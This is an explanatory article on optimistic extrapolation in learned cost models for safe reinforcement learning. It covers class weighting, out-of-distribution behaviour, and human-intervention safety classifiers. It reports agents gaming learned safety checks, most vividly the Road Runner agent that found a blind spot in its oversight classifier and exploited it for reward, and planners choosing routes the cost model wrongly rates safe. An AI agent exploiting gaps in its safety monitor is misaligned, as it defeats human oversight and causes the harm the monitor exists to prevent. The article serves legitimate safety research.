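# Optimistic Extrapolation of Learned Cost and Constraint Functions

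## Why a cost model trained on few violations calls unseen dangers safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. At each step the agent observes a state, such as a robot's position and speed or a camera image, then takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records harm such as a collision. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost under a limit.

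In a simulator, a programmer can write the cost as a rule because the program holds the position of every obstacle. Outside simulators there is often no such rule, so engineers train a model to predict cost from recorded examples. The recordings contain few violations, sometimes none, because engineers don't want to crash robots or cars to collect data. A model trained on them tends to predict low cost for states unlike any in the recordings, including some dangerous ones. This error, called optimistic extrapolation, might do little harm in ordinary prediction, where unfamiliar inputs are rare, but a reinforcement learning agent uses the faulty predictions to choose where to go next.

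### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. If r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, the task is to find the policy that will

maximize E[Σ γ^t r_t]  subject to  E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d.

E is the average over all the ways an episode can go under the policy, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit. Most studies of constrained reinforcement learning use this form, as Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A limit above zero allows some violations. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) require the expected cost to be zero. Their agents learn from offline data, a fixed set of recordings that the agents cannot add to by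 acting, so the new policy must also stay close to the recorded behaviour.

The cost function usually gives 1 to states that break the safety constraint and 0 to all others. Infeasible states therefore also get 0, because they don't break the constraint yet, even though no action from them can prevent a violation. Ma and colleagues point out that this signal comes only after the dangerous act. An agent must therefore encounter danger many times to learn what to avoid, and once it stops encountering danger, it receives no further penalty and can lose what it learned. In Safety Gym, a common set of simulated tasks, none of the standard methods they ran converged to a policy without violations when the cost limit was set to zero.

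A cost model replaces the true cost function with a prediction. It is usually a classifier that takes a state and outputs p, the probability that the state is a violation. Training lowers the classifier's cross-entropy, which is its average penalty over the data. The penalty is −ln p for a violation and −ln(1 − p) for a safe state, so when p is 0.002, it is about 6.2 for a violation and about 0.002 for a safe state.

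Many systems also learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, so that the agent can test plans without carrying them out. Xue and colleagues train an ensemble of several such models by minimizing the squared distance between the predicted and recorded next states. The models' predictions agree where the data determine the answer and often diverge where data are sparse, so engineers use the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Planning with a dynamics model can also lead to optimistic cost estimates, because a plan can pass through imagined states that are as far from the cost model's training data as any the agent would meet in the real world.

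### Ten thousand states and twenty violations

Suppose a robot carries boxes around a warehouse. Its operators have labelled 10,000 recorded states, and 20 of them are violations, all collisions with shelves. A model that classifies every state as safe is right about 9,980 of them, so it is 99.8% accurate even though it misses all 20 violations.

Cross-entropy training does better than this wherever the inputs help to tell safe from unsafe. Where they carry no information, the model can do no better than output one constant p for all of them. The average penalty is then

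−0.002 ln p − 0.998 ln(1 − p),

and setting its derivative to zero gives 0.002/p = 0.998/(1 − p), so p = 0.002. The best uninformed prediction is the base rate, the share of violations in the data. As a statement about a random recorded state this is correct. It becomes an error when somebody reads it as evidence about a particular state that the recordings say nothing about.

The standard remedy multiplies the penalty on each violation by a weight w. With k violations among n states, the uninformed prediction becomes wk/(wk + n − k). A natural choice for w is the ratio of safe states to violations. Here that ratio is 9,980/20 = 499, which raises the prediction from 0.002 to 0.5.

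Engineers can leave the training alone and move the alarm threshold instead. Let C_FA be the harm of a false alarm and C_MD the harm of a missed danger. Flagging a state costs (1 − p)C_FA on average and letting it pass costs p·C_MD, so flagging is the better choice whenever

p > C_FA/(C_FA + C_MD).

If a missed danger is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 1/1,001, just under 0.001, so a prediction of 0.002 sets off the alarm. Giving violations more weight in training makes the same correction as lowering the threshold. For example, a weight of 499 with a threshold of 0.5 flags the same uninformed states as no weighting with a threshold of 1/500.

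This has limited benefit. Suppose the model has learned nothing and predicts 0.002 for every state. Flagging all 10,000 states causes 9,980 false alarms, while flagging none causes 20 missed dangers, which weigh as much as 20,000 false alarms. The rational policy is therefore to flag every state, which prevents the robot from ever leaving its charging station.

With zero violations, k = 0 and the formula predicts 0 for every weight. The threshold is always above zero, so the alarm never sounds, however much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. A prior can raise the prediction, for instance by adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary safe state to the data. The prediction becomes 1/10,002, so the alarm sounds only if a missed danger is more than 10,001 times worse than a false alarm, and even that caution comes entirely from the imaginary data.

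### Rare dangers and absent dangers

The warehouse has a loading dock with a two-metre drop at its edge. The robot's operators always kept it away from there, so none of the 10,000 states shows the dock and none of the 20 violations is a fall. Shelf collisions are rare in the data, which is class imbalance, and falls are missing altogether, which is a failure of coverage. People confuse the two problems because both lead to missed dangers, but remedies for imbalance do not improve coverage. Giving violations a weight of 499 makes shelf collisions count more in training but adds no information about the dock.

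Importance weighting, the general method behind class weights, estimates an average over one distribution q from samples of another distribution p by multiplying each sample by q(x)/p(x). Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, note that practitioners use the method when the two distributions share support, meaning that everything that can occur under q can also occur under p. A large weight can make up for imbalance, where p(x) is small and q(x) is larger, but no finite weight exists where coverage is missing and p(x) is zero.

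Recordings with no violations still let us estimate an upper limit on the violation rate in the population they came from. If the true rate is v, the chance of drawing n safe states in a row is (1 − v)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n ln(1 − v) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, which gives v ≈ 3/n. So if all 10,000 states had been safe, we could say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.0003.

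This bound holds only if the samples are independent, and consecutive states on one trip are not. If the 10,000 states come from 100 trips, and whatever makes a trip dangerous lasts the whole trip, the effective sample size is closer to 100 and the bound is closer to 3%.

The other condition is harder to meet, because the bound covers only the distribution that the operators sampled, and a new policy visits a different one. If the new policy visits no state more than M times as often as the recordings did, its violation rate is at most M times the old rate, so the bound weakens to 3M/n. With M = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.3. No M exists for a policy that crosses the dock, because the recordings never visit it. The dock could be missing from the data even without a strict ban. If it made up one state in 10,000 of normal operation, 10,000 independent samples would miss it with a probability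 of about 37%.

Adding more violations to the training data does not by itself stop a model from calling unseen dangers safe. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) present a method that learns how fast the probability of staying safe decays after each action. They tested it on a robot arm that picks up a bowl of almonds and pours them into a pan, using 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures by spilling or collision. Failures outnumbered successes, so the dataset did not have the usual shortage of failures. They still list the method's dependence on failure labels as a limitation, and write that it may struggle to distinguish truly safe regions from regions with little data, especially when it learns offline.

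### What networks predict far from their data

The arithmetic so far assumes that a model predicts the base rate when it has no information, but a neural network has no rule that makes it do this. It computes an output for any input, and for years the common view was that its outputs for inputs far from the training data were erratic and overconfident.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. They trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as corrupted photographs, or sketches in place of photographs. They measured the difference by how easily a separate small classifier could tell the new inputs from the old. The easier it was, the closer the networks' predictions came to a single constant, the answer that gives the lowest average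 loss if the network must ignore its input. Under cross-entropy, this constant is the share of each label in the training data. If the warehouse model behaves the same way, its prediction for the loading dock drifts towards 0.002.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" traces the drift toward a constant prediction to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, the bias. In a trained network, the matrices respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. The paper found that the accumulated biases were close to the best constant, the single prediction that minimizes average training loss.

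Whether this drift towards a constant is dangerous depends on the constant. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues let a model either classify an image or abstain, with a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For a network trained to predict these rewards, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each of the ten classes and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as images grew noisier. A standard classifier trained on the same images never abstained. The drift made the reward-predicting network more cautious, but a cost model trained mostly on safe states would drift towards a low cost and so treat unfamiliar states as safe.

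The constant prediction also makes the network's uncertainty hard to detect. In a balanced ten-class problem, it spreads the probability evenly, and an engineer can read the resulting entropy of 3.3 bits as a sign that the network can't distinguish the classes. A prediction of 0.2% unsafe and 99.8% safe has an entropy of about 0.02 bits, which looks like confidence.

Kang and colleagues also reported exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. One kind of speckled noise did the same in a network that estimates age from faces, possibly because the network treated uneven texture as wrinkles. They could not fully explain when the drift occurs, but later work has explained part of it. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that, on unfamiliar questions, language models default to the distribution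 of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. Changing only the labels on those examples changed the default. This suggests that a few strange states labelled unsafe might disproportionately shift a cost model's default, although the experiments concern question answering, not cost models.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied several methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The underlying classifiers were trained on image sets in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. They tended to assign out-of-distribution images to the common classes, and the detectors tended to reject genuine members of the rare classes as out-of-distribution. In a cost model trained on few violations, "safe" is the common class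 and "violation" is the rare one, so a detector built on that model would be prone to accept unknown dangers as safe and to reject known ones as out-of-distribution.

Other networks' outputs keep changing instead of settling on a constant. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that for a broad class of very wide networks, some training sets make the output grow without limit far from the data. Adding a single layer of normalization, which rescales the signal to a standard size, keeps the output bounded. In their small experiments, plain networks continued the trend they had at the edge of the data, while normalized ones levelled off. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, explain when each behaviour occurs. High-dimensional inputs, normalization and outputs confined to probabilities favour the constant,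 while a network with few inputs, no normalization and an unbounded output extends its last slope. They trained a network of the second kind on the curve x² between −3 and 3, and beyond 3 it roughly followed the straight line 6x − 9.

Many robots' cost models take a handful of numbers as input and no images, so the second pattern matters too. A cost model's logit, the log of the odds p/(1 − p), can grow without limit, where p is the predicted probability of a violation. Suppose the warehouse model has learned from shelf collisions that the logit is 2 − 4 × (distance to the nearest shelf in metres). It predicts 0.5 at half a metre and 0.00005 at three metres. The loading dock is far from any shelf, so the prediction there is even lower, well below the base rate and any threshold an engineer would plausibly set. If the model's input were speed instead, and collisions were more frequent at high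 speed, the same straight-line extension would make it predict near-certain violation at speeds nobody has tried. That extrapolation is pessimistic and probably sensible.

Whether a model extrapolates optimistically from safe data thus depends on the data and on where the danger lies, not on a general law of neural networks. A model that predicts a constant away from its training data is optimistic because violations were rare in that data. A model that continues a trend is optimistic if the danger lies in the direction in which the recorded danger was falling. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible, middling prediction arouses less suspicion than an obviously extreme one.

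Ensembles are the usual way to catch such cases, but they can fail too. Rocha and colleagues tested them on a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Given the right rule, the training data fully determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries, yet ensembles of deep networks answered those queries wrongly and with confidence. A cost model trained without violations is a more extreme case. Every member of the ensemble is trained only on the label "safe" and can fit it by predicting a cost close to zero everywhere. If they all do so, they agree as closely at the loading dock as in the aisles.

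### Why class weights fade in large networks

In large networks, weighting violations by 499 during training often has no lasting effect. It looks like an easy safeguard because, if predictions for unfamiliar inputs fall back on a constant, the weight should raise that constant to 0.5.

Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network, the standard type for images, to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly shifted the predictions early in training, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models then gave a test image the same label. Models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the starting point did.

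A large network can fit every training example, whereas a small model must get some wrong, and the weights on the examples determine which. Earlier theory had shown that, on data a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent on the cross-entropy of a linear classifier moves towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the points lie, so multiplying the penalty on a point does not change it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the effect formally.

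Another experiment by Byrd and Lipton is closer to the warehouse example because they made the training data imbalanced, discarding most of the cats or most of the dogs. The networks then assigned more images to the majority class, even when the images showed something else entirely or were random noise. Weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. In their balanced experiments, L2 regularization, which penalizes large network weights, had restored some of the effect of class weights. In a smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), it did not do so when the classes were imbalanced.

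*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows why weights help for a while. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40, separated common from rare by step 150, and told the rare ones apart only at step 183. With weights, it improved on all of these distinctions together, by about step 70. In a simplified mathematical model, distinctions with more examples behind them take less time to learn, and the right weights cancel that difference. Training reaches the same end point with or without weights.

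So the engineers could stop training early. To decide when, they need to test the model on violations kept out of training, and the warehouse has 20 violations in total. If they set aside five, the measured share of missed dangers can change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

Another option is to keep a large network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which is too small to fit everything. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) derives the best weight for the rare class in that case, assuming bell-shaped classes and a squared loss. This weight is larger than the ratio of the classes, and it exists only if the number of features entering the layer is less than twice the number of rare examples. Twenty violations therefore support fewer than 40 features. With 20 features, the formula gives a weight of 997, compared with a class ratio of 499. Beyond 40 features,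 no weight makes the error on violations as low as the error on safe states. The theory describes very large samples, so these figures are only a rough guide for 20 violations. With no violations, the condition fails for any number of features.

Discarding safe states does change what a large network predicts, as Byrd and Lipton found, so the operators could keep only 20 safe states to match the 20 violations. But discarding the other 9,960 labelled states would remove most of their coverage.

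### How optimization makes the error worse

The robot now has two delivery routes. One runs close to the shelves, and the robot has driven it many times. The other is a shortcut across the loading dock that does not appear in the data. The cost of a route is the probability of a violation along it, and the limit d is 0.02.

| Route | Reward | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known route | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
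| Unvisited shortcut | 12 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

Both predictions are under the limit, so a planner that maximizes reward takes the shortcut. The true cost there is 25 times the limit.

The obvious adjustments fail because the model ranks the routes wrongly and each adjustment preserves that ranking. Many methods subtract a penalty λ × cost from the reward and raise λ until the agent satisfies the constraint. Any λ above about 4.1 would return the planner to the known route if it used the true costs, but no λ does so with the predicted costs, because the shortcut has both the higher reward and the lower predicted cost. Tightening the limit to d = 0.005 makes things worse, since it forbids the known route and leaves only the shortcut. An alarm threshold of 1/1,001 stops both routes. A weight of 499, even if it worked perfectly, would raise the predictions to 0.5 for the shortcut and 0.83 for the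 known route, leaving them in the same order.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because the held-out states come from the same recordings and contain no dock either. If drivers choosing their own routes crossed the dock on one trip in 1,000, the shortcut would add 0.0005 to the average violation rate, which is easy to overlook. A planner crosses it on every trip, and the rate becomes 0.5. The more thoroughly an agent optimizes against a cost model, the less the outcome depends on the model's average accuracy. A game-playing agent has exploited a trained classifier's mistakes in this way.

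Search also makes unbiased prediction errors lead to optimism, because it favors routes whose costs are underestimated. Suppose ten routes each have a true cost of 0.03, above the limit of 0.02, and the predictions are right on average with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each route has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but the chance that at least one does is 82%, and the lowest of the ten predictions averages about 0.015. A planner searching for a permissible route will therefore usually find one that actually exceeds the limit.

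The same effect appears in safety critics, which are learned estimates of an action's future cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) notes that minimizing over noisy cost estimates biases the result downward even if the noise averages zero. It compared several methods' estimates with true costs measured over 1,000 episodes and found the estimates consistently and significantly too low across environments. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found severe underestimation and frequent breaches of the cost limit in SAC-Lag, a standard method that trades reward against cost through an adjustable penalty. The bias can compound because an estimate that is too low becomes the training target for earlier states.

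*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) argues that estimation errors should be worse for cost than for reward. A reward estimate only needs to rank actions correctly, but a cost estimate must also have the right level because the agent compares it with a fixed limit. If every reward estimate is two points too low, the agent still picks the best action. If the limit is 0.02 and every cost estimate is 0.02 too low, the agent can reach twice the limit.

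The almond-pouring experiment tested selection by learned safety score on a real robot arm. At each step, Jang and colleagues drew 50 candidate actions from a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations and ranked them by that score. Choosing higher-scoring candidates generally brought more successes and fewer accidents, but choosing the very highest made the results worse. The tenth-highest score worked best. They attribute the decline to the top-scoring actions being more often unlike anything in the data. Each setting had only 20 trials, so the exact rank means little, but the worse results at the top fit the argument that the highest score in a batch is the most likely to result from an error.

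An agent that learns by acting can correct such an error: it takes the shortcut, falls off the dock, and learns from the violation. Ma and colleagues describe this drawback. An agent trained only on offline data can't correct the error before it is deployed. Xue and colleagues' version of the problem requires the policy to stay close to recorded behaviour, which would keep the robot off the dock but also off every safe shortcut missing from the data.

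## A classifier that copies human interventions in Atari games

The warehouse planner finds the cost model's mistake by comparing predictions, but an agent that learns by trial and error can find such a mistake by chance and then keep exploiting it because doing so earns reward. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) documents a case of this in an Atari game. The researchers wanted agents to learn without a single violation, even at the start of training, so a person watched each agent and blocked dangerous actions until a classifier had learned to do the blocking.

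### From a human overseer to a classifier

Two of the same researchers had helped to outline the scheme in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). It places a program between the agent and its environment. If the agent tries to step into lava in a grid maze, the program blocks the action, leaves the agent where it was and returns a large negative reward. In a small maze, the program can store every blocked action in a table, and the person supervising the agent can stop watching once the table is complete. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so for larger problems Abel, Salvatier and colleagues proposed training a classifier on the person's decisions and letting it take over once it passes a test on held-out examples. Their experiment used a hand-written speed check in place of a person.

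They also proved that an overseer with imperfect knowledge can block actions safely. Suppose the overseer estimates the long-run value of every action with an error of at most β, and allows only actions whose estimate is within 2β of the highest estimate in that state. The best action is always allowed, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's estimate is at most β too high. By the same reasoning, no allowed action is more than 4β worse than the best. The proof needs the error bound to hold in every state, including those nobody has visited, and a classifier trained on a narrow set of examples is not guaranteed to satisfy it. Abel and colleagues listed this among the open problems, along with the fact that the states the classifier must judge change as the agent learns.

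Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agent themselves, with the games slowed down so that they could react. For about 4.5 hours, the overseer watched every frame, replaced each dangerous action with a safe one and penalized the agent for trying it. The system recorded the image, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. A small convolutional network then learned to predict the blocking decisions and served as a safety filter for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

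Atari games contain no real dangers, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain events to treat as dangerous. In Pong the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. An overseer can prevent all of these events at the last moment, so the experiments largely left out infeasible states, where no action can prevent the dangerous event.

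They took three precautions against missed dangers. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, they gave violations and safe examples equal total weight in training. For the same two games, they also cleaned the labels by hand, reviewing recorded episodes and checking frames where the trained classifier's output differed from the label. In all three games, they set the alarm threshold to avoid missing any danger, accepting false alarms as a result. Their procedure is to start with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raise it until the agent can learn the game.

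In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents committed no violations and still played well, whereas agents without oversight committed more than 10,000 violations in each game. The Pong classifier also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that used a different learning algorithm and one that had earlier received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The second agent is a severe test because it seeks out violations. But there is only one way to break the rule in Pong, and the training data contained many examples of it.

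### The top right corner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that flees from a coyote and collects birdseed for points. The player loses a life if the bird touches the coyote. Researchers already knew that an agent could score more by dying at exactly the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second, which takes a long time to master. Training would therefore reinforce any such death that the classifier failed to block.

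An early version of the classifier kept deaths rare, apart from a few spikes, for 16 million frames. Then the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the bird running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the classifier missed these deaths because the position looked unlike any other. In preliminary runs, agents had found different gaps in an even earlier version.

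The long quiet period was weak evidence of safety. Even if the agent had gone 16 million frames without a death, the 3/n rule would have put the death rate below about two in ten million per frame only for its behaviour during those frames. That behaviour changed once the agent found the corner and began going there routinely.

Equal weighting should have given some protection, since it raises the uninformed prediction to 0.5, which a low threshold would catch. Perhaps the classifier extended a pattern from its training data to the corner, such as deaths happening lower on the screen, instead of making an uninformed prediction. Or the threshold may have been so high that an uninformed prediction passed.

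The researchers then looked for labelling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. A small correction can have a large effect because violations are rare. If 120 of the 20,000 frames show violations, mislabelling 12 of them as safe alters only 0.06% of the labels, but it hides a tenth of the violations and trains the classifier to let similar frames through. Mislabelling a safe frame as a violation can also cause problems. To miss no dangers, the threshold must be below the score of every frame labelled as a violation, so a single mistake of this kind can lower it until the game is unplayable.

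It is less clear why the correction stopped the agent from exploiting the corner, since it added no new frames and so did not improve coverage. The corrected mistakes may have included frames from the top of the screen, or the agent may not have found a comparable trick in the second run. The better classifier still let through one death per 10,000 frames, which would mean 1,600 deaths over another 16 million frames.

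### Why penalties did not stop the violations

As a comparison, Saunders and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard, which lets the agent act freely but penalizes it heavily for each violation. A person again blocked violations at first, but afterwards the agent was only penalized for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could get in an episode, so no violation could bring a net gain. In Space Invaders, the penalty could not be that large because the learning algorithm clipped every reward to plus or minus one. Violations became much rarer than without oversight, but their rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

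To find the cause in Pong, they counted the violations attempted by an agent guarded by the classifier. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled its actions from its learned probabilities or always took the most likely one.

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | On | 0.012 |
| Always the likeliest | On | 0.079 |
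| Drawn at random | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the likeliest | Off | 0 |

Only switching off learning lowered the rate. With learning on, the rate was higher when the agent always took the likeliest action, which suggests that random choices were not the main cause. The agent was forgetting. Once the penalties stop, each update of the network for other situations can also change what the agent does near the forbidden zone. After the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. At 0.3, it soon tries the action again, and it relearns to avoid it only through the new penalty.

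The scheme never stops using the separate classifier because it cannot forget in this way once its training has ended. Since it also stops learning, a gap like the one in Road Runner remains until somebody notices it and retrains the classifier.

### The price of a label

The human labour in this scheme follows from a short calculation. If a person needs t seconds to judge one observation and must judge n of them, the total time is C = t × n. Safe observations are plentiful, so the number of violations determines n. If the classifier needs N violations, and one turns up in every ρ observations, then n = ρ × N and

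C = t × ρ × N.

For Pong, Saunders and colleagues measured t = 0.8 seconds, ρ = 166 and N = 120, which multiply to 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours. These values are for an agent that has just started learning and constantly drifts into the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away, and only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted violation. If the overseer had started with an agent like that, collecting the same 120 violations would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Each violation would have taken about 22 hours of watching instead of about two minutes.

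A safer agent therefore makes its own safety classifier slower to train. The classifier is still needed, because the agent may forget what it has learned or meet a setting where the lesson does not carry over. The overseer's penalties add to the delay. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, and after a few penalties for shooting the left barrier it stayed beyond that barrier's outer edge. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the data contained no shots at them. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead.

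This shortcut isn't available in other games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where walking off a ledge is fatal, they estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which they treat as the limit of human speed, a person would need 116 days to watch them all without a break, or about a year of eight-hour days.

Most of the remedies they proposed would reduce one of the factors. Classifiers that learn from fewer examples would lower N, and so might overseers who explain what makes an action dangerous instead of only blocking it. Agents that seek out violations early would lower ρ. Agents that learn faster would have mixed effects, since they explore a game sooner but also stop making instructive mistakes sooner. The person could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar states and return when it approaches unfamiliar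 ones, or the system could block any unfamiliar action until the person has judged it. Either approach requires a detector of unfamiliar states that never fails, and building one is close to the original problem.

Their last proposal was to give the agent a dynamics model so that it could predict harm it had never seen. Chemists similarly avoid some substances that have never harmed anyone, because they can predict what would happen.

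### Checking the next ten steps in imagination

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) took up that proposal. Judging one action at a time is enough only if every danger can be averted at the last moment. A vehicle with momentum must brake earlier, before it enters an infeasible state. Before every real action, the system therefore simulates the current policy for up to ten steps in each of several dynamics models. An ensemble of classifiers, trained on the same human labels from different random starting points, scores each simulated step. If the average score at any step exceeds the threshold, a planner searches for a safer sequence of actions and carries out the first one.

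In one test, a sliding puck had to reach a target without touching a block. One version of the puck could stop within a single step, while the other needed 12 or 13 steps to brake from top speed. Xu and colleagues rebuilt the earlier scheme with the same classifiers and planner but without looking ahead. It worked with the quick-stopping puck but failed with the slower-braking one and in three simulated robot tasks. The version that looks ahead came close to zero violations with both pucks and reduced them in the robot tasks. The number of imagined steps made little difference once it was large enough, but choosing it requires knowledge of the task.

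They dealt with forgetting by storing safe and unsafe experience separately and sampling equally from both, so that the agent keeps training on old violations. They also reduced the time people spent labelling. The dangers were easy to recognize, so each judgement took 0.1 seconds. During the oversight phase they hid the environment's penalties, which kept the agent from learning to avoid obstacles, and they started some episodes close to an obstacle. Three hours of labelling were enough for the pucks and a robot arm, and about five for a four-legged walker.

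The ensemble protects less against optimistic extrapolation than one might expect. The system blocks an action only if the classifiers' average score is above 0.96, or 0.99 in two of the tasks. If three classifiers output 1 and the fourth outputs 0.8, the average is 0.95 and the system allows the action, so disagreement makes the system more likely to allow an action. A pessimistic rule would use the highest score and block the action in this example.

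The method also gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the dynamics models disagree, and shrinks the bonus where the classifiers predict a violation. The bonus is therefore largest in unfamiliar states where the classifiers predict no violation, which would include states with a danger missing from the labels. The experiments could not reveal this weakness because each task had a single kind of danger and the labels covered it well.

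### Interventions that do not mark danger

Saunders and colleagues blocked an action only if they considered it unacceptable under any circumstances, so each block marked a violation. Recent work trains models on interventions by people who step in for other reasons. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when it had stopped making progress. Depending on the participant and task, only 52% to 70% of their corrections were better than the action the robot had proposed.

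Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working alongside an AI agent that browses the web. Users stepped in to correct errors, but also to state a preference they had not mentioned earlier or to get past a captcha. The researchers then trained language models to predict these interventions, which occurred at about one step in seven. The best model was right on 85.3% of test steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. Its F1 score, which combines the share of interventions caught with the share of predicted interventions that were correct, was 0.302, compared with 0.257 for a rule that predicts an intervention at every step.

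A model trained on such labels predicts whether a person would step in, so it is a poor substitute for a cost model. It would raise false alarms whenever a robot is slow, and the number of recorded interventions would overstate N, the number of violations it has learned from.

In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) accept that most human interventions respond to a lack of progress, and they automate those. Their system takes over when its estimate of progress stagnates or falls, and steers the robot towards a state from which earlier attempts succeeded. On five tasks with a real robot arm, people controlled 14.6% of the steps during training, down from 34.3%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. However, the system may not take over if the robot is progressing quickly on its task but is about to have an accident.

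Clear instructions to the operator can make the labels match danger more closely. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single operator took over a robot hand only when it was about to drop an object or leave its workspace. A learned dynamics model predicted the probability of a takeover at the next step. During training, the agent received a penalty for actions that raised this probability, but the prediction was never used to block an action. At the end of training on a drawer-opening task, the operator was in control 1.8% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a version without the model. The trained hand also succeeded more often on all five tasks without human help, although each result comes from one training run.

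Their formula has a weakness in unfamiliar states, where the learned risk has the least influence. It includes a penalty for disagreement among the dynamics models, but it multiplies all the penalties by a factor that approaches zero as disagreement grows.

A learned intervention rule can also decide when an agent should ask for help. In Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, an expert watches only the first one or two drives of a simulated car. A model then learns to give high scores to actions that differ from the expert's, and the car asks for help when its planned action scores in the top 5%. The training labels depend on what the agent would do now in states where the expert once acted, so old demonstrations provide new examples as the agent changes. With the same amount of expert time, the car completed 82% of its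 test drives, against about 60% for methods that ask when an ensemble disagrees. In one example, the ensemble gave no warning when a car ahead swerved. The expert was a trained network, so these experiments do not show how well the method works with hesitant or inconsistent people.

Interventions also give the agent little information about what it should do instead. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether. They corrected this by keeping the agent's policy close to an earlier one that had already learned something about landing.

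### A threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

Saunders and Sastry's team chose its threshold by trial. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) derives one from the data. A person watches a robot's runs and stops each one that becomes unsafe, which yields a set of unsafe states. The classifier flags a new state if it lies within a threshold distance r of any of them. To set r, the method leaves out each recorded unsafe state in turn and measures its distance to the nearest of the others. If future unsafe states come from the same distribution, a suitable r guarantees that the expected share of them the classifier misses stays below a chosen level ε.

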